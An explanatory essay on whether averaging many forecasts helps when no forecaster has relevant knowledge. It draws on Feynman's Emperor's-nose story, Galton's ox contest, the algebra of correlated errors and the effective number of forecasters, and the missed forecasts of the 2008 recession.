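# Can pooling many forecasts help when no forecaster has relevant knowledge?

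## Pooled forecasts and events nobody has knowledge of

A pooled forecast combines the forecasts of several people or models, usually by averaging them. If three colleagues put the chance of a strike at 20%, 30% and 40%, their pooled forecast is 30%. Central banks pool economists' predictions of growth and inflation, and forecasting websites pool probabilities from thousands of volunteers. Pooling has a good record because part of each forecaster's mistake is individual noise, which is unrelated to the others' mistakes, so one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. Averaging doesn't remove shared error, which is any mistake that all the forecasters make in the same direction. How useful a pooled forecast is therefore depends on what its contributors know, and when an event has never happened before, perhaps none of them knows anything relevant.

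The physicist Richard Feynman (1985) illustrates this problem with a story in *Judging Books by Their Covers*, a chapter of the memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* about serving in 1964 on a commission that chose mathematics textbooks for California's schools. Nobody is allowed to see the Emperor of China, so someone who wants to know the length of the Emperor's nose travels all over the country, asks people to guess, and averages their answers. The result seems very accurate because so many people answered, but none of them had seen the nose. Feynman concluded that in such a case "you don't improve your knowledge of the situation by averaging."

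Something similar actually happened when a publisher was late with the third book of a set and sent the commission the covers with blank pages between them. Six of the ten commission members rated it anyway, compared with eight or nine for other books, and its average was slightly higher than those of the other two books in the set. Feynman guessed that busy reviewers had put down some number, trusting that plenty of other people were reading the book. An average doesn't show whether the people who gave the ratings had read the book.

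The usual example of successful pooling is a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton later analysed the guesses, and most retellings repeat small errors in his published figures. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found that the dressed weight and the mean of the 787 legible guesses were both 1,197 pounds. The median guess, which Galton preferred as a summary, was 1,208. Individual guesses were typically much worse than either. A quarter of the visitors guessed 1,162 pounds or less, and a quarter guessed 1,236 or more.

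An exact hit is partly luck. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, so the mean of 787 independent guesses would still typically be off by about 2 pounds (62 divided by the square root of 787). But a shared error of even 20 pounds would have stood out, and there was no sign of one.

The crowd missed by so little because the guessers could look at the ox, and many of them knew oxen. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) mentions butchers and farmers among them, alongside others who relied on whatever information they could pick up. F. H. Perry-Coste of Cornwall objected in *Nature* that cattle people were probably the great majority at such contests, that many competed often and corrected their estimates by experience, and that the result was therefore the voice of experts, not of the people. In *Ballot Box*, Galton (1907) replied that 800 entrants were too many to be mostly experts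 and that the wildest guesses were too wild, but admitted he had no facts to test this. Whoever was right, even the most ignorant visitor in Plymouth could see the animal, whereas the Emperor's subjects had no such information about him.

### Probabilities, scores and missing records

Guesses about oxen are weights. Forecasts of events are usually probabilities, and judging them takes a few terms.

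The Brier score is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Forecasters are calibrated if events happen about as often as their forecasts imply. On days when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, because rain on a single 30% day doesn't show that the forecaster is bad.

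A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If 5 of a rocket's 100 launches failed, its base rate of failure is 5%. The set of past cases, here the 100 launches, is the reference class.

An unprecedented event has no close past cases, so its base rate is missing or depends on a disputed reference class. For the first crewed landing on Mars, one forecaster might count the crewed Moon landings, another might count the robotic landings on Mars, and a third might say that neither is very informative. These choices lead to different base rates or none, and no record could settle who chose well.

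### Four states of knowledge

Galton's crowd had some relevant knowledge and Feynman's had none, but how knowledge is distributed among a crowd's members matters just as much as whether they have any.

Pooling helps most when each forecaster holds a different piece of the relevant knowledge. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) gives the example of a patient who has an MRI scan and a blood test. One doctor sees only the scan and puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 0.9. Another sees only the blood test and also says 0.9. The average is 0.9, but anyone who saw both results would be more confident than that. How much more depends on the base rate. Suppose the tests err independently. If half of such patients are healthy, each result turns even odds into 9 to 1, and the two together give 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. If 80% of such patients are healthy, the joint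 answer is about 95%. In both cases, plain averaging fails to use all the available knowledge, and the sensible pooled forecast lies outside the range of the individual ones.

Sometimes only a few members of a crowd have relevant knowledge. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling 2024) models such a crowd as a mix of "laypeople", who have only public information, and "mavens", who also have private evidence. Suppose the public information points to a value s, the truth is θ, a share p of the crowd are mavens, and each maven gives weight w to the private evidence and 1 − w to the public information. In a large crowd, the mavens' private evidence averages out to the truth, and the mean of all the guesses is s + pw(θ − s). With one maven in ten and a weight of one half, the pooled forecast moves only 5% of the way from s to θ, so averaging loses most of what the mavens collectively know.

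Asking each member of a crowd to also predict the others' average guess can partly recover knowledge that averaging dilutes, but it cannot supply knowledge that no member has. Mavens, the members with private evidence, expect the others to lack that evidence, so their own guesses differ from their predictions of the others' average. The gap shows which way the private evidence points. Rilling's version moves the mean by twice the gap, and it beat the plain mean on all twelve data sets tried, which included calorie counts, grocery prices and basketball games. In theory, the gap is zero in a crowd with no mavens, so the method leaves the mean unchanged.

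That leaves two cases in which no member knows more than the rest. In one, everyone has the same partial information. When p is zero in Rilling's formula, the mean is s, whether the group has ten people or ten million. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) states the contrast formally. If the experts share every signal, each one's estimate is already the best the group's information allows, and a second expert can only help by averaging out mistakes.

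Feynman's nose belongs here, I would argue, more than it belongs with pure ignorance.

The Emperor's subjects have never seen his nose, but they know roughly how long noses are. Suppose their guesses centre on a typical length of 5 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The average of a million guesses will typically fall within about a hundredth of a millimetre of 5 centimetres. This is a precise measure of what people believe about noses in general, but if the Emperor's nose is 6.2 centimetres long, the average is wrong by 1.2 centimetres, an error that its precision seems to rule out.

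A second opinion also helps less when it draws on the same information as the first. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) consider two judgments that are each wrong 20% of the time. Both are wrong together 4% of the time if the errors are independent, and 20% of the time if the errors are fully shared. Real groups fall somewhere between, and a simple formula uses the degree of overlap to calculate the most error that averaging can remove. Beaumaster and Schrater also had three copies of one AI model judge the same teammate in cooperative tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, a single copy was wrong 11% of the time and all three were wrong together 9% of the time, compared with about 0.15% if their errors had been independent. People's errors also overlapped, but less.

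When forecasters know nothing about a question, their guesses can still err in the same direction, and then a bigger crowd makes things worse. If they answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, the pooled forecast would be a harmless 50%, but people rarely guess that randomly. *Group Judgments* (Sunstein, 2005) reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked colleagues at the University of Chicago how many pounds the fuel of a space shuttle weighs. The answer is about 4 million. The median guess was 200,000, while one enormous guess pulled the mean up to 55.8 million. A blog post, Laboratorium's *And the Results Are In* (2007), repeated the exercise with readers' guesses at the capacity of a tanker, and 12 of the 14 were too low. The blogger suspected that very large numbers make people uncomfortable. Both samples are tiny, but they fit this pattern. Sunstein explains it with the Condorcet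 jury theorem, which concerns majority votes between a right and a wrong answer. If each voter is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right about 74% of the time, rising towards 100% as the group grows. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, the figure falls towards zero. With 101 voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

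Forecasters usually have some information about a real unprecedented event, such as a news story, a theory or a loose analogy, but they tend to start from the same information. Sometimes the knowledge is divided among them, as it was before the first Moon landing, when different engineers had tested the engines, the lander and the guidance computer.

Forecasters who share the same information can look like forecasters who each know something different. Ten forecasters of a first-ever event may all be interpreting the same public record, even if they come from different professions, give different probabilities and cite different analogies. Their forecasts would then not be ten separate pieces of evidence. If the two doctors in the earlier example had both seen the same scan and nothing else, they would still each say 0.9, but the right pooled forecast would be 0.9 instead of 0.95 or more.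 The doctors give the same probabilities in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires knowing what information each forecaster has that the others lack.

### Two meanings of "help"

People who say that pooling helps may mean that the pooled forecast does better than a typical member of the group, or that it does better than an ignorance baseline. An ignorance baseline is a simple rule that uses no special knowledge, such as always saying 50%, predicting no change or extending the trend. These claims are very different, and the difference matters a great deal for events without precedent.

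Reia and Fontanari (2020) state in *Wisdom of crowds* that the squared error of the average guess equals the average squared error of the members minus the variance of their guesses. A variance is never negative, so the average guess can never have a larger squared error than its members have on average. Because this is algebra, it holds whether the members know something about the quantity, as with the ox, or nothing, as with the Emperor's nose.

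Suppose three forecasters assign probabilities of 2%, 5% and 20% to an event that has never happened before, and it happens. Averaging them gives a pooled forecast of 9%, with a Brier score of 0.828. The forecasters' individual scores average 0.834, so pooling helped slightly. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored better, at 0.25.

The guarantee is also limited, because an average forecast can beat the members' average error and still do worse than most members. Half of Sunstein's colleagues guessed 200,000 pounds or less and missed by under 4 million, while the mean of all the guesses missed by almost 52 million. Averaging works better for professionals, though not as well as in the ox example. In nearly 10,000 sets of forecasts from a long-running survey of American economists, Reia and Fontanari found that the average beat every member in fewer than 2% of cases and beat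 most members in fewer than 70%.

The forecasting website Metaculus separates the two meanings with two scores, defined in its *Scores FAQ*. The Peer score compares a forecast with the other forecasts on the same question. The Baseline score compares it with chance, which on a yes-or-no question means 50%. Both use the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The 9% forecast earns a Peer score of about +43 against its three contributors and a Baseline score of about −247, so someone who reads only the Peer score could think that the crowd did well.

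One event is weak evidence about a forecast's quality, because things with a 9% chance do sometimes happen. The comparison becomes fair over many questions, but the result then depends on the baseline. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* uses 0.25, the Brier score from always saying 50%. That can be far too easy to beat when the events have never happened before. If 5% of the possible first-ever events on a list happen, a forecaster who says 0% to all of them scores 0.05 just by assuming that nothing new will happen. A pooled forecast that scores 0.10 on that list is better than the 50% baseline but worse than always saying 0%.

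A pooled forecast of something new must therefore be compared both with its members' forecasts and with the toughest ignorance baseline that suits the question. The cases that follow, from the 2008 financial crisis to crowds of AI models, include both comparisons.

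## Working out how much error averaging can remove

A few lines of algebra prove that a pooled forecast's squared error never exceeds the average squared error of its members, and the proof shows where the improvement comes from.

Let g be one member's forecast, ḡ the average of all the members' forecasts, and G the true value. Each member's error splits into two pieces:

g − G = (g − ḡ) + (ḡ − G)

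The piece g − ḡ is the member's distance from the pooled forecast. The piece ḡ − G is the pooled forecast's own error, which is the same whichever member we look at. Squaring the right-hand side gives (g − ḡ)² + 2(g − ḡ)(ḡ − G) + (ḡ − G)². Now average this over all the members. The middle term vanishes, because the distances above the average and the distances below it add up to zero. What remains is

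members' average squared error = spread + pooled forecast's squared error

where the spread is the variance of the members' forecasts. This equation is the error identity.

In the earlier example, three forecasters gave 2%, 5% and 20% to an event that then happened. Their distances from the pooled 9% are 7, 4 and 11 percentage points, so the spread is (0.07² + 0.04² + 0.11²) / 3, or 0.0062. This equals the difference between the members' average Brier score, 0.8343, and the pooled forecast's, 0.8281. If the event had not happened, the members would have averaged 0.0143 and the pooled forecast would have scored 0.0081, again a difference of 0.0062.

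Anyone who can see the individual forecasts can therefore calculate, before the outcome is known, exactly how much the pooled forecast will improve on the average score of those forecasts. The error that remains depends on the outcome, and in this example it could have been either 0.0081 or 0.8281.

Reia and Fontanari point out that the identity doesn't mean more disagreement makes a pooled forecast better, because nobody can change the spread while holding the members' average error fixed. A wild guess usually increases both. They also examined forecasts of nominal GDP from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey of American economists. The average forecast tended to be less accurate when the economists disagreed more, so a wide spread seems mostly to be a sign of a hard question. The rank correlation between spread and error was 0.31 for forecasts of the current quarter,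 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for a year ahead.

### Forecasters who answer at random

Suppose the members of a group know nothing, and each answers a yes-or-no question by picking a number at random between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. If the event happens, a member who picked x scores (1 − x)², which averages 1/3. If it doesn't happen, the member scores x², which also averages 1/3. The variance of the picks is 1/12. A very large group's average will be 50%, and its score will be 1/3 − 1/12, which is 1/4.

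A smaller group's average varies around 50%, and its expected score is 1/4 + 1/(12n), where n is the number of members. That is 0.333 for one member, 0.258 for ten and 0.2501 for a thousand.

Pooling has removed a quarter of the average member's error, which brings the crowd exactly to the ignorance baseline of always saying 50%. The crowd therefore scores 25% better than its average member without knowing anything about the event. Some rules for combining forecasts push the crowd's forecast away from 50%, which here could only add error on average.

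In practice, uninformed guesses are rarely spread so evenly. Suppose the forecasters know nothing specific about the event but all assume that unheard-of things seldom happen, so they pick numbers at random between 0 and 20%. The pooled forecast is then about 10%, which scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. It does better than always forecasting 50% only if fewer than 30% of such events happen. The variance of the forecasts is only 0.0033, so pooling barely changes the score, which depends almost entirely on whether the forecasters' shared assumption is right.

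### Error correlation and the effective number of forecasters

The identity describes one set of forecasts and one outcome. Working out how much error averaging should remove over many questions takes a model of how forecasters' mistakes are related. In the usual one, the expected squared error of the average of n forecasts is

b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Here b is the bias, the forecasters' average error over many questions. If a group of economists overestimates growth by half a percentage point on average, b is half a point. Each forecaster's error varies around b from one question to the next, with variance σ² and standard deviation σ. The error correlation ρ measures how strongly two forecasters' errors move together. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake.

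The factor in square brackets comes from counting pairs. The variance of an average of n errors is the sum of the error covariances over all n² pairings of forecasters, divided by n². In n of these pairings a forecaster is paired with themselves, and each contributes σ². The other n(n − 1) pairings match two different forecasters, and each contributes ρσ². Adding these up and dividing by n² gives σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

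As the group grows, averaging removes the individual noise, σ²(1 − ρ)/n, which shrinks towards zero. The other two terms, b² and σ²ρ, are the shared error, and they stay the same however many people join. The bias b pushes every forecast in the same direction on every question. The σ²ρ term comes from mistakes that everyone makes together, which can be too high on one question and too low on the next.

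Real groups contain better and worse forecasters, and some pairs think more alike than others. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) showed that under very weak conditions the formula still gives the average performance of groups of each size drawn from such a panel, as long as σ² and ρ reflect the panel's average variance and average dependence.

The formula also gives the effective number of forecasters, which is how many independent forecasters would do as well as the actual, correlated group. The average of m independent forecasters has a variance of σ²/m. Setting that equal to σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n] and solving for m gives

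effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Error correlation ρ | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters | Ceiling, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

When n is large, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the effective number approaches 1/ρ. With an error correlation of 0.5, a thousand forecasters are about as good as two independent ones, and a million would be hardly any better. Even with a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to distinguish from zero in practice, a thousand forecasters are only about as good as 91 independent ones.

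Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out limits of this kind for information sources whose errors jointly follow a normal distribution, and found that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, looked for an intuitive explanation of what they called a surprising result, that one more expert usually adds very little if that expert's errors are correlated with those of the experts already consulted.

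Averaging removes most of the error it can with the first few forecasters. By the formula, adding a second forecaster removes about six times as much squared error as adding the eleventh through the fiftieth combined, whatever ρ is. In the Fuqua School of Business's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, the decision researcher Jack Soll estimates a smaller advantage for the second person. His rule of thumb is that going from one person to two helps as much as going from 10 to 50.

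A less accurate forecaster can be a better addition than a more accurate one. Suppose a forecaster has an average squared error of 1 and no bias. Averaging their forecasts with those of an equally good colleague, whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first forecaster's, reduces the squared error to 0.9. Averaging them instead with those of someone whose squared error is 1.5, but whose errors are unrelated to the first forecaster's, reduces it to 0.625.

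High correlation also makes it easier for one good forecaster to beat the group. A very large unbiased pool has a typical error (the square root of its expected squared error) of √ρ times that of a single member. If ρ is 0.8, an expert whose typical error is 11% smaller than the others' does as well as the pool. If ρ is 0.1, the expert's error would have to be 68% smaller. The pooled forecast is always a better choice than a member picked at random, but a member whom someone has good reason to trust may need to be only slightly more accurate than the others to match the pool.

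The effective number describes only σ², so it can be high even when the bias is large. If a thousand forecasters all lean two points too high on average and their errors are otherwise unrelated, the effective number is a thousand, but the pooled forecast is still about two points too high.

### Why nobody can measure ρ on a single question

Two forecasters' errors are correlated if one tends to be too high on the same questions as the other. Correlation therefore describes errors across a series of questions and does not apply to a single question, which gives only one error from each forecaster.

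Suppose ten forecasters estimate the cost of the first accident of some new kind. Their estimates cluster around $25 billion, but the accident costs $40 billion, so all ten are about $15 billion too low. The forecasters may always underestimate costs, which would be a bias. Or they may have relied on the same wrong assumption this time and be just as likely to overestimate next time, which would be a high ρ with no bias. The ten errors look the same in both cases. Adding $15 billion to the next forecast would correct a bias, but it would introduce a new error if the shared error was a one-off.

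Before the event there is even less to go on, because only the spread of the forecasts is visible. Their expected variance around their average is σ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/n), so very different combinations of σ and ρ can produce the same spread. For example, one large group might have a σ of 1 percentage point and a ρ of 0, and another a σ of 10 points and a ρ of 0.99. In both, the forecasts scatter around their average with a standard deviation of about 1 point, so a reader can't tell the groups apart from the forecasts alone. If neither group has a bias, the first group's average will be almost exactly right, and the second group's will typically be about 10 points off.

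Estimating ρ therefore requires other questions that the same forecasters, or similar ones, have answered. For an unprecedented event, this assumes that the forecasters' errors will be related in the same way as they were on ordinary questions, and the new forecasts cannot confirm that.

### Forecasts on both sides of the truth

There is a simpler way to see when averaging helps, without using variances. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) uses the word "bracketing" for two estimates that fall on different sides of the truth. *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) gives an example in which the true value is 100. If two judges say 110 and 120, their errors are 10 and 20, which average 15. The mean of their estimates is 115, which is also off by 15, so averaging does no better than picking one judge at random would on average. If they say 110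 and 80, their errors are again 10 and 20, but the mean of their estimates is 95, which is off by only 5.

Measured by absolute error, averaging beats the typical member only if some forecasts are too high and others too low. With squared error, the pooled forecast gains a little even when all the forecasts miss in the same direction. If the true value is 100, estimates of 110 and 120 have squared errors of 100 and 400, an average of 250, while the pooled estimate of 115 has a squared error of 225. The gain of 25 is the spread, and it arises because squaring penalises errors of 10 and 20 more than two errors of 15. The pooled forecast is still 15 away from the truth.

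Forecasts of a single yes-or-no event can never bracket the truth, because the outcome counts as either 0 or 1 and every probability lies between them. When the event happened, the forecasters who said 2%, 5% and 20% were off by 98, 95 and 80 percentage points, an average of 91. The pooled forecast of 9% was also off by 91 points. Its Brier score was slightly better than the forecasters' average only because the Brier score penalized the forecaster who said 2% more heavily.

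For quantities such as dates and costs, the rate of bracketing also gives a rough estimate of ρ. If errors are unbiased and follow a bell curve, two forecasters with unrelated errors will bracket the truth half of the time. The rate falls to a third if ρ is 0.5, and to about a fifth if ρ is 0.8.

Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century, such as the discovery of electricity. The students were typically off by about 130 years. Two students' guesses fell on opposite sides of the true date only 17.6% of the time, which would correspond to a ρ of about 0.85. Averaging a student's guess with another student's reduced its error by 7.1% on average.

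They also had the students guess twice. Students who were just told to guess again bracketed the truth with their two guesses 7.9% of the time, and averaging the two removed only 0.3% of the error. Other students had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and guess again on that basis. Their two guesses bracketed the truth 13.6% of the time, and averaging removed 4.1% of the error, more than half of what averaging with a second person's guess would have removed. Presumably the students already had some of the missing knowledge and hadn't used it, in which case the method couldn't have helped people who had none.

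In Larrick and Soll's experiments, participants often assumed that averaging two people's estimates is no more accurate than picking one of them at random. This mistake was less common when the estimates frequently bracketed the truth or when the bracketing was easy to see. People who make it would undervalue a pooled forecast when the forecasters err in different directions. If the forecasters all err in the same direction, though, the belief is true, at least for absolute error.

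### Error correlations among professional forecasters

Economists' forecasts are useful for measuring ρ because the same kinds of question come up every quarter and the outcomes are known soon afterwards. Diebold and colleagues used growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023. For each quarter and each group size from 1 to 20, they drew 30,000 random groups of forecasters, averaged each group's forecasts, and compared the squared error with that of a single forecaster.

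As the groups grew, the squared error levelled off at about 80% of a single forecaster's for growth and about 60% for inflation. In a model without bias, a very large group's squared error is ρ times a single forecaster's, so these figures imply error correlations of about 0.8 and 0.6. The survey's panel has had around 40 members since 1990, but averaging their forecasts reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent forecasters of growth or 1.6 of inflation would. The typical error, which is the square root of the squared error, falls by only about 11% for growth and 23% for inflation. Groups of five to ten forecasters achieved nearly all of the benefit.

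Pooling removed 25% of the error of people who answered at random, compared with about 20% of the error of professional economists forecasting growth. The share of error that averaging removes therefore doesn't show how much the forecasters know. A group with more shared knowledge may have less noise to cancel.

Diebold and colleagues attribute the difference between growth and inflation to how economists forecast them. Very simple models that predict growth from its own recent values are hard to beat in the short run, so forecasters make similar predictions. Inflation is harder to describe, so they use a wider range of models and their errors overlap less. The results also suggest that growth is effectively unpredictable three quarters ahead, so even professionals with decades of data can lack relevant knowledge when forecasting less than a year ahead.

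Another reason for the overlap is that forecasters as a group are slow to take in news. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), which also finds significant correlation among the survey's errors, cites earlier work showing that the average forecast underreacts to news while individual forecasters typically overreact to it. Both can be true if each forecaster sees only part of the news, overreacts to that part and misses the rest. The average then still moves too little, which leaves an error shared across the panel.

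Forecasts from formal models overlap at least as much. *Combining Economic Forecasts* (Clemen and Winkler, 1986) compared the forecasts of American output that four major econometric models produced between 1971 and 1982, before and after adjusting for inflation, at four horizons each. The simple average of the four models had a squared error 4% to 11% below that of the typical model, which by the formula corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.85 to 0.95. The model from the company Data Resources had a smaller squared error than the average in six of the eight comparisons. Such a result is to be expected when a pool's members make nearly the same mistakes, but nobody could have known in 1971 which model to pick.

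In the same study, correlations between the models' errors were hard to use even after they had been measured. Clemen and Winkler also tried weighting the models by their accuracy and the correlations between their errors over the previous 20 quarters. This did worse than the simple average in seven of the eight comparisons, often by a lot. When correlations are high, small changes in their estimated values cause large changes in the weights, and 20 quarters were too few to estimate the correlations precisely. For an unprecedented event, there are no past errors from which to estimate them.

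The overlap was even worse among stock analysts, who predict companies' earnings per share. *Experts' earning forecasts* found that the analysts' forecasts were 3 to 10 times closer to one another than to the actual earnings. By the error identity, averaging could have removed only about 1% to 10% of their squared error. The analysts' agreement made their forecasts look several times more accurate than they were.

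### How often the crowd beats its members

Stories about the wisdom of crowds, like that of the Plymouth ox, often feature an average that beats nearly everyone. José Fontanari and colleagues have tested how common that is by treating each question in the Survey of Professional Forecasters as a guessing contest. Their largest test, in Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, covered 15,455 contests on 20 economic indicators, typically with 35 forecasters each. The mean forecast beat every forecaster in 1.5% of the contests and most of them in 67%. The median beat every forecaster in 2.6%. The median can never lose to more than half of the forecasters, because those on the far side of it from the truth are further away.

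These figures are hard to judge without knowing how an ideal crowd would do. In their earlier test on 8,650 contests, Reia and Fontanari had also simulated such crowds, replacing the economists in each contest with forecasters whose guesses were just as spread out but were independent and centred on the true value. The simulated crowds beat all of their members in 16.3% of contests and most of their members in 99.8%, compared with under 2% and under 70% for the real crowds. Even an ideal crowd usually loses to at least one member, because when 35 people guess around the right answer, one of them will probably land very close to it.

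The gap between the real and simulated crowds comes from shared error. In 85% of the contests, the real crowd's average missed the truth by a margin that the average of independent, unbiased forecasters would reach less than one time in twenty. The simulated crowds were about ten times more accurate than the real ones. Calculating a pooled forecast's margin of error from the number of forecasters and the spread of their forecasts assumes a crowd like the simulated ones.

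Reia and Fontanari also found a contest in which about 85% of the 39 forecasters did better than the average forecast. Four forecasters had given numbers that were far off, which pulled the average away from the others. Those four also raised the average of the individual squared errors, so the average forecast's squared error was still lower than that.

Siqueira Neto and Fontanari also compared the size of the errors. On average, the crowd missed the true value by about 20%, a randomly chosen economist by about 22%, and the winner of each contest by 15%. The winner is known only afterwards, so nobody choosing a forecast could have counted on that 15%. ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts an indicator from its own past values, is the ignorance baseline here and missed by 31%. A few contests with huge errors raise all of these averages, and the crowd was within 5% of the true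 value in 58% of contests.

The crowd beat the baseline by 11 percentage points, but a single economist picked at random beat it by 9, so pooling added the other 2. The 9 points came from what the economists knew about the economy, so a crowd without relevant knowledge would not have gained them.

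## Checking for a shared error: the 2008 financial crisis

The economists whose pooled forecasts beat a simple extrapolation in ordinary years also forecast 2008, and almost all of them got it badly wrong. While American house prices were rising, lenders gave mortgages to many subprime borrowers, people with poor credit histories. When prices began to fall in 2006, large numbers of these borrowers defaulted, and banks and funds lost heavily on securities backed by their mortgages. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. The American recession, which lasted from December 2007 to June 2009, was the most severe since the Second World War. Pooling could not correct the forecasts because their errors ran in the same direction. But the forecasts are dated, so we can ask what a reader could have noticed before anyone knew the outcome.

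### How far off the forecasts were

In October 2007, research staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, forecast growth of 2.6% for 2008. Judging by forecasters' errors from 1986 to 2006, actual growth had about a 70% chance of landing between 1.3% and 3.9%. *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (Potter, 2011), a review of the bank's record, put actual growth at −3.3%, 5.9 percentage points below the forecast.

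The staff did even worse on unemployment. Their April 2008 forecast for the end of 2009 was 4.4 percentage points too low, or more than six million unemployed people. Past errors had suggested a 70% chance that the forecast would be within 0.7 points. If such errors followed a bell curve, a miss this large would be six standard deviations and should happen about once in a billion forecasts. Potter points out that the bell-curve assumption is wrong.

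Government statisticians first estimated that growth in 2008 was mildly negative, then revised the figure to −3.3% over three years. Potter notes that the forecasts look less bad against the first estimate. Unemployment figures hardly change after publication, so the 4.4-point miss on unemployment is the safer measure of forecast error.

The staff also assigned probabilities to outcomes worse than 2.6%, and they saw more risk of a bad year than of an unusually good one. But until the autumn of 2008, they gave less than a 15% chance to a recession as deep as the one already under way.

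Private forecasters were no better. The Blue Chip consensus, which usually averages the monthly forecasts of more than 50 business economists, stayed very close to the New York Fed's forecasts. In April 2007, *Economic Forecasts* (Gavin, 2007) listed four forecasts of growth in 2008: 3.0% from Blue Chip, 3.0% from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, 2.88% from the Federal Reserve's policy committee and 3.1% from the White House. The highest and lowest were less than a quarter of a point apart, and all four were more than six points too high by the estimate Potter used.

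By the end of the year the forecasts had slipped a little. The median was 2.5% in the Chicago Fed's *U.S. Economic Growth Will Be Somewhat Below Potential in 2008* (2007) and 2.1% in *US Economic Outlook End-Year 2007* (2007), a survey by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association. Business economists in a survey covered by Financial Planning expected 2.8%. They identified the right causes, naming weakness in housing and tighter credit as the most likely triggers of a recession.

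Forecasters abroad missed the recession too. Ahir and Loungani (2014), on the economics site VoxEU, counted 62 cases in 2008 and 2009 in which a country's output fell over the year. In every case, private economists' average growth forecast as of September of the year before was zero or higher.

Missing 62 recessions out of 62 is less damning than it sounds, because most of them had the same cause, and the misses are closer to one very large failure than to 62 separate ones. An average growth forecast can also stay above zero when forecasters think a recession is quite likely. If they see a 30% chance that output will shrink by 2% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%, their average forecast is growth of 1.5%.

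Something like this happened in February 2008. The Bond Buyer's *Philly Fed Forecasters See Much Weaker Growth* reported that participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters expected 0.7% growth in the current quarter but gave a 47% chance that output would fall that quarter and a 43% chance that it would fall in the next. According to the Associated Press' *Philadelphia Fed Survey Predicts No Recession*, the survey's organisers announced that the forecasters were "not predicting a contraction". This was true of the growth forecasts, but it was misleading because the forecasters thought a contraction was almost as likely as not.

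On whether a recession would come, these probabilities were close to the ignorance baseline of 50%. The forecasters were much further off about its depth. According to the blog post *Economists: 49% Chance of Recession* (2008), the 52 economists in that month's Wall Street Journal survey put the chance of a recession at 49%. They also gave a 39% chance that a recession, if one came, would be worse than the previous two, both mild. Multiplying 49% by 39% gives a chance of about 19% for anything worse than a mild recession.

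*Professional Forecasters See Slower GDP Growth*, in The Bond Buyer, reported that the August 2008 Survey of Professional Forecasters still forecast economic growth in every quarter. Lehman failed a few weeks later, and output shrank at an annual rate of 6.3% in the last quarter of the year. Even after Lehman's failure, when 96% of the business economists in a survey reported by CFO believed a recession had begun, 60% of them expected it to be relatively contained.

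### What the record already showed in 2007

A reader of these forecasts in 2007 could have checked how accurate earlier ones had been. In 2000 the economist Prakash Loungani wrote in the Financial Times that economists' record of failing to predict recessions was "virtually unblemished". Of 60 recessions around the world in the 1990s, private forecasters predicted two a year ahead and were still missing about 40 seven months ahead, according to figures Loungani repeated on the blog The Unassuming Economist (2012). These recessions hit different countries in different years, so they are better evidence that forecasters habitually miss recessions than the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009 are. Loungani and Trehan's *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* (2002) reported that almost nobody had predicted the 2001 American recession.

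This record shows how little a pooled forecast of growth revealed about the risk of a recession. Suppose that output falls in one year out of ten, and that forecasters never predict a fall in a year of growth. In the 1990s they predicted growth before 58 of the 60 recessions, or 97%. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a recession after a forecast of growth is

0.1 × 0.97 / (0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 9.7%

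The chance was 10% before the reader saw the forecast. Fifty economists agreeing that the economy will grow lowers it by less than half a percentage point.

Later counts fit the same pattern. The Unassuming Economist's *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018) extended the analysis to 63 countries from 1992 to 2014, and Loungani saw little reason to change the earlier conclusion. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported a count by Andrew Brigden of Fathom Consulting, who found that the International Monetary Fund had predicted four of the 469 downturns since 1988 by the spring of the preceding year.

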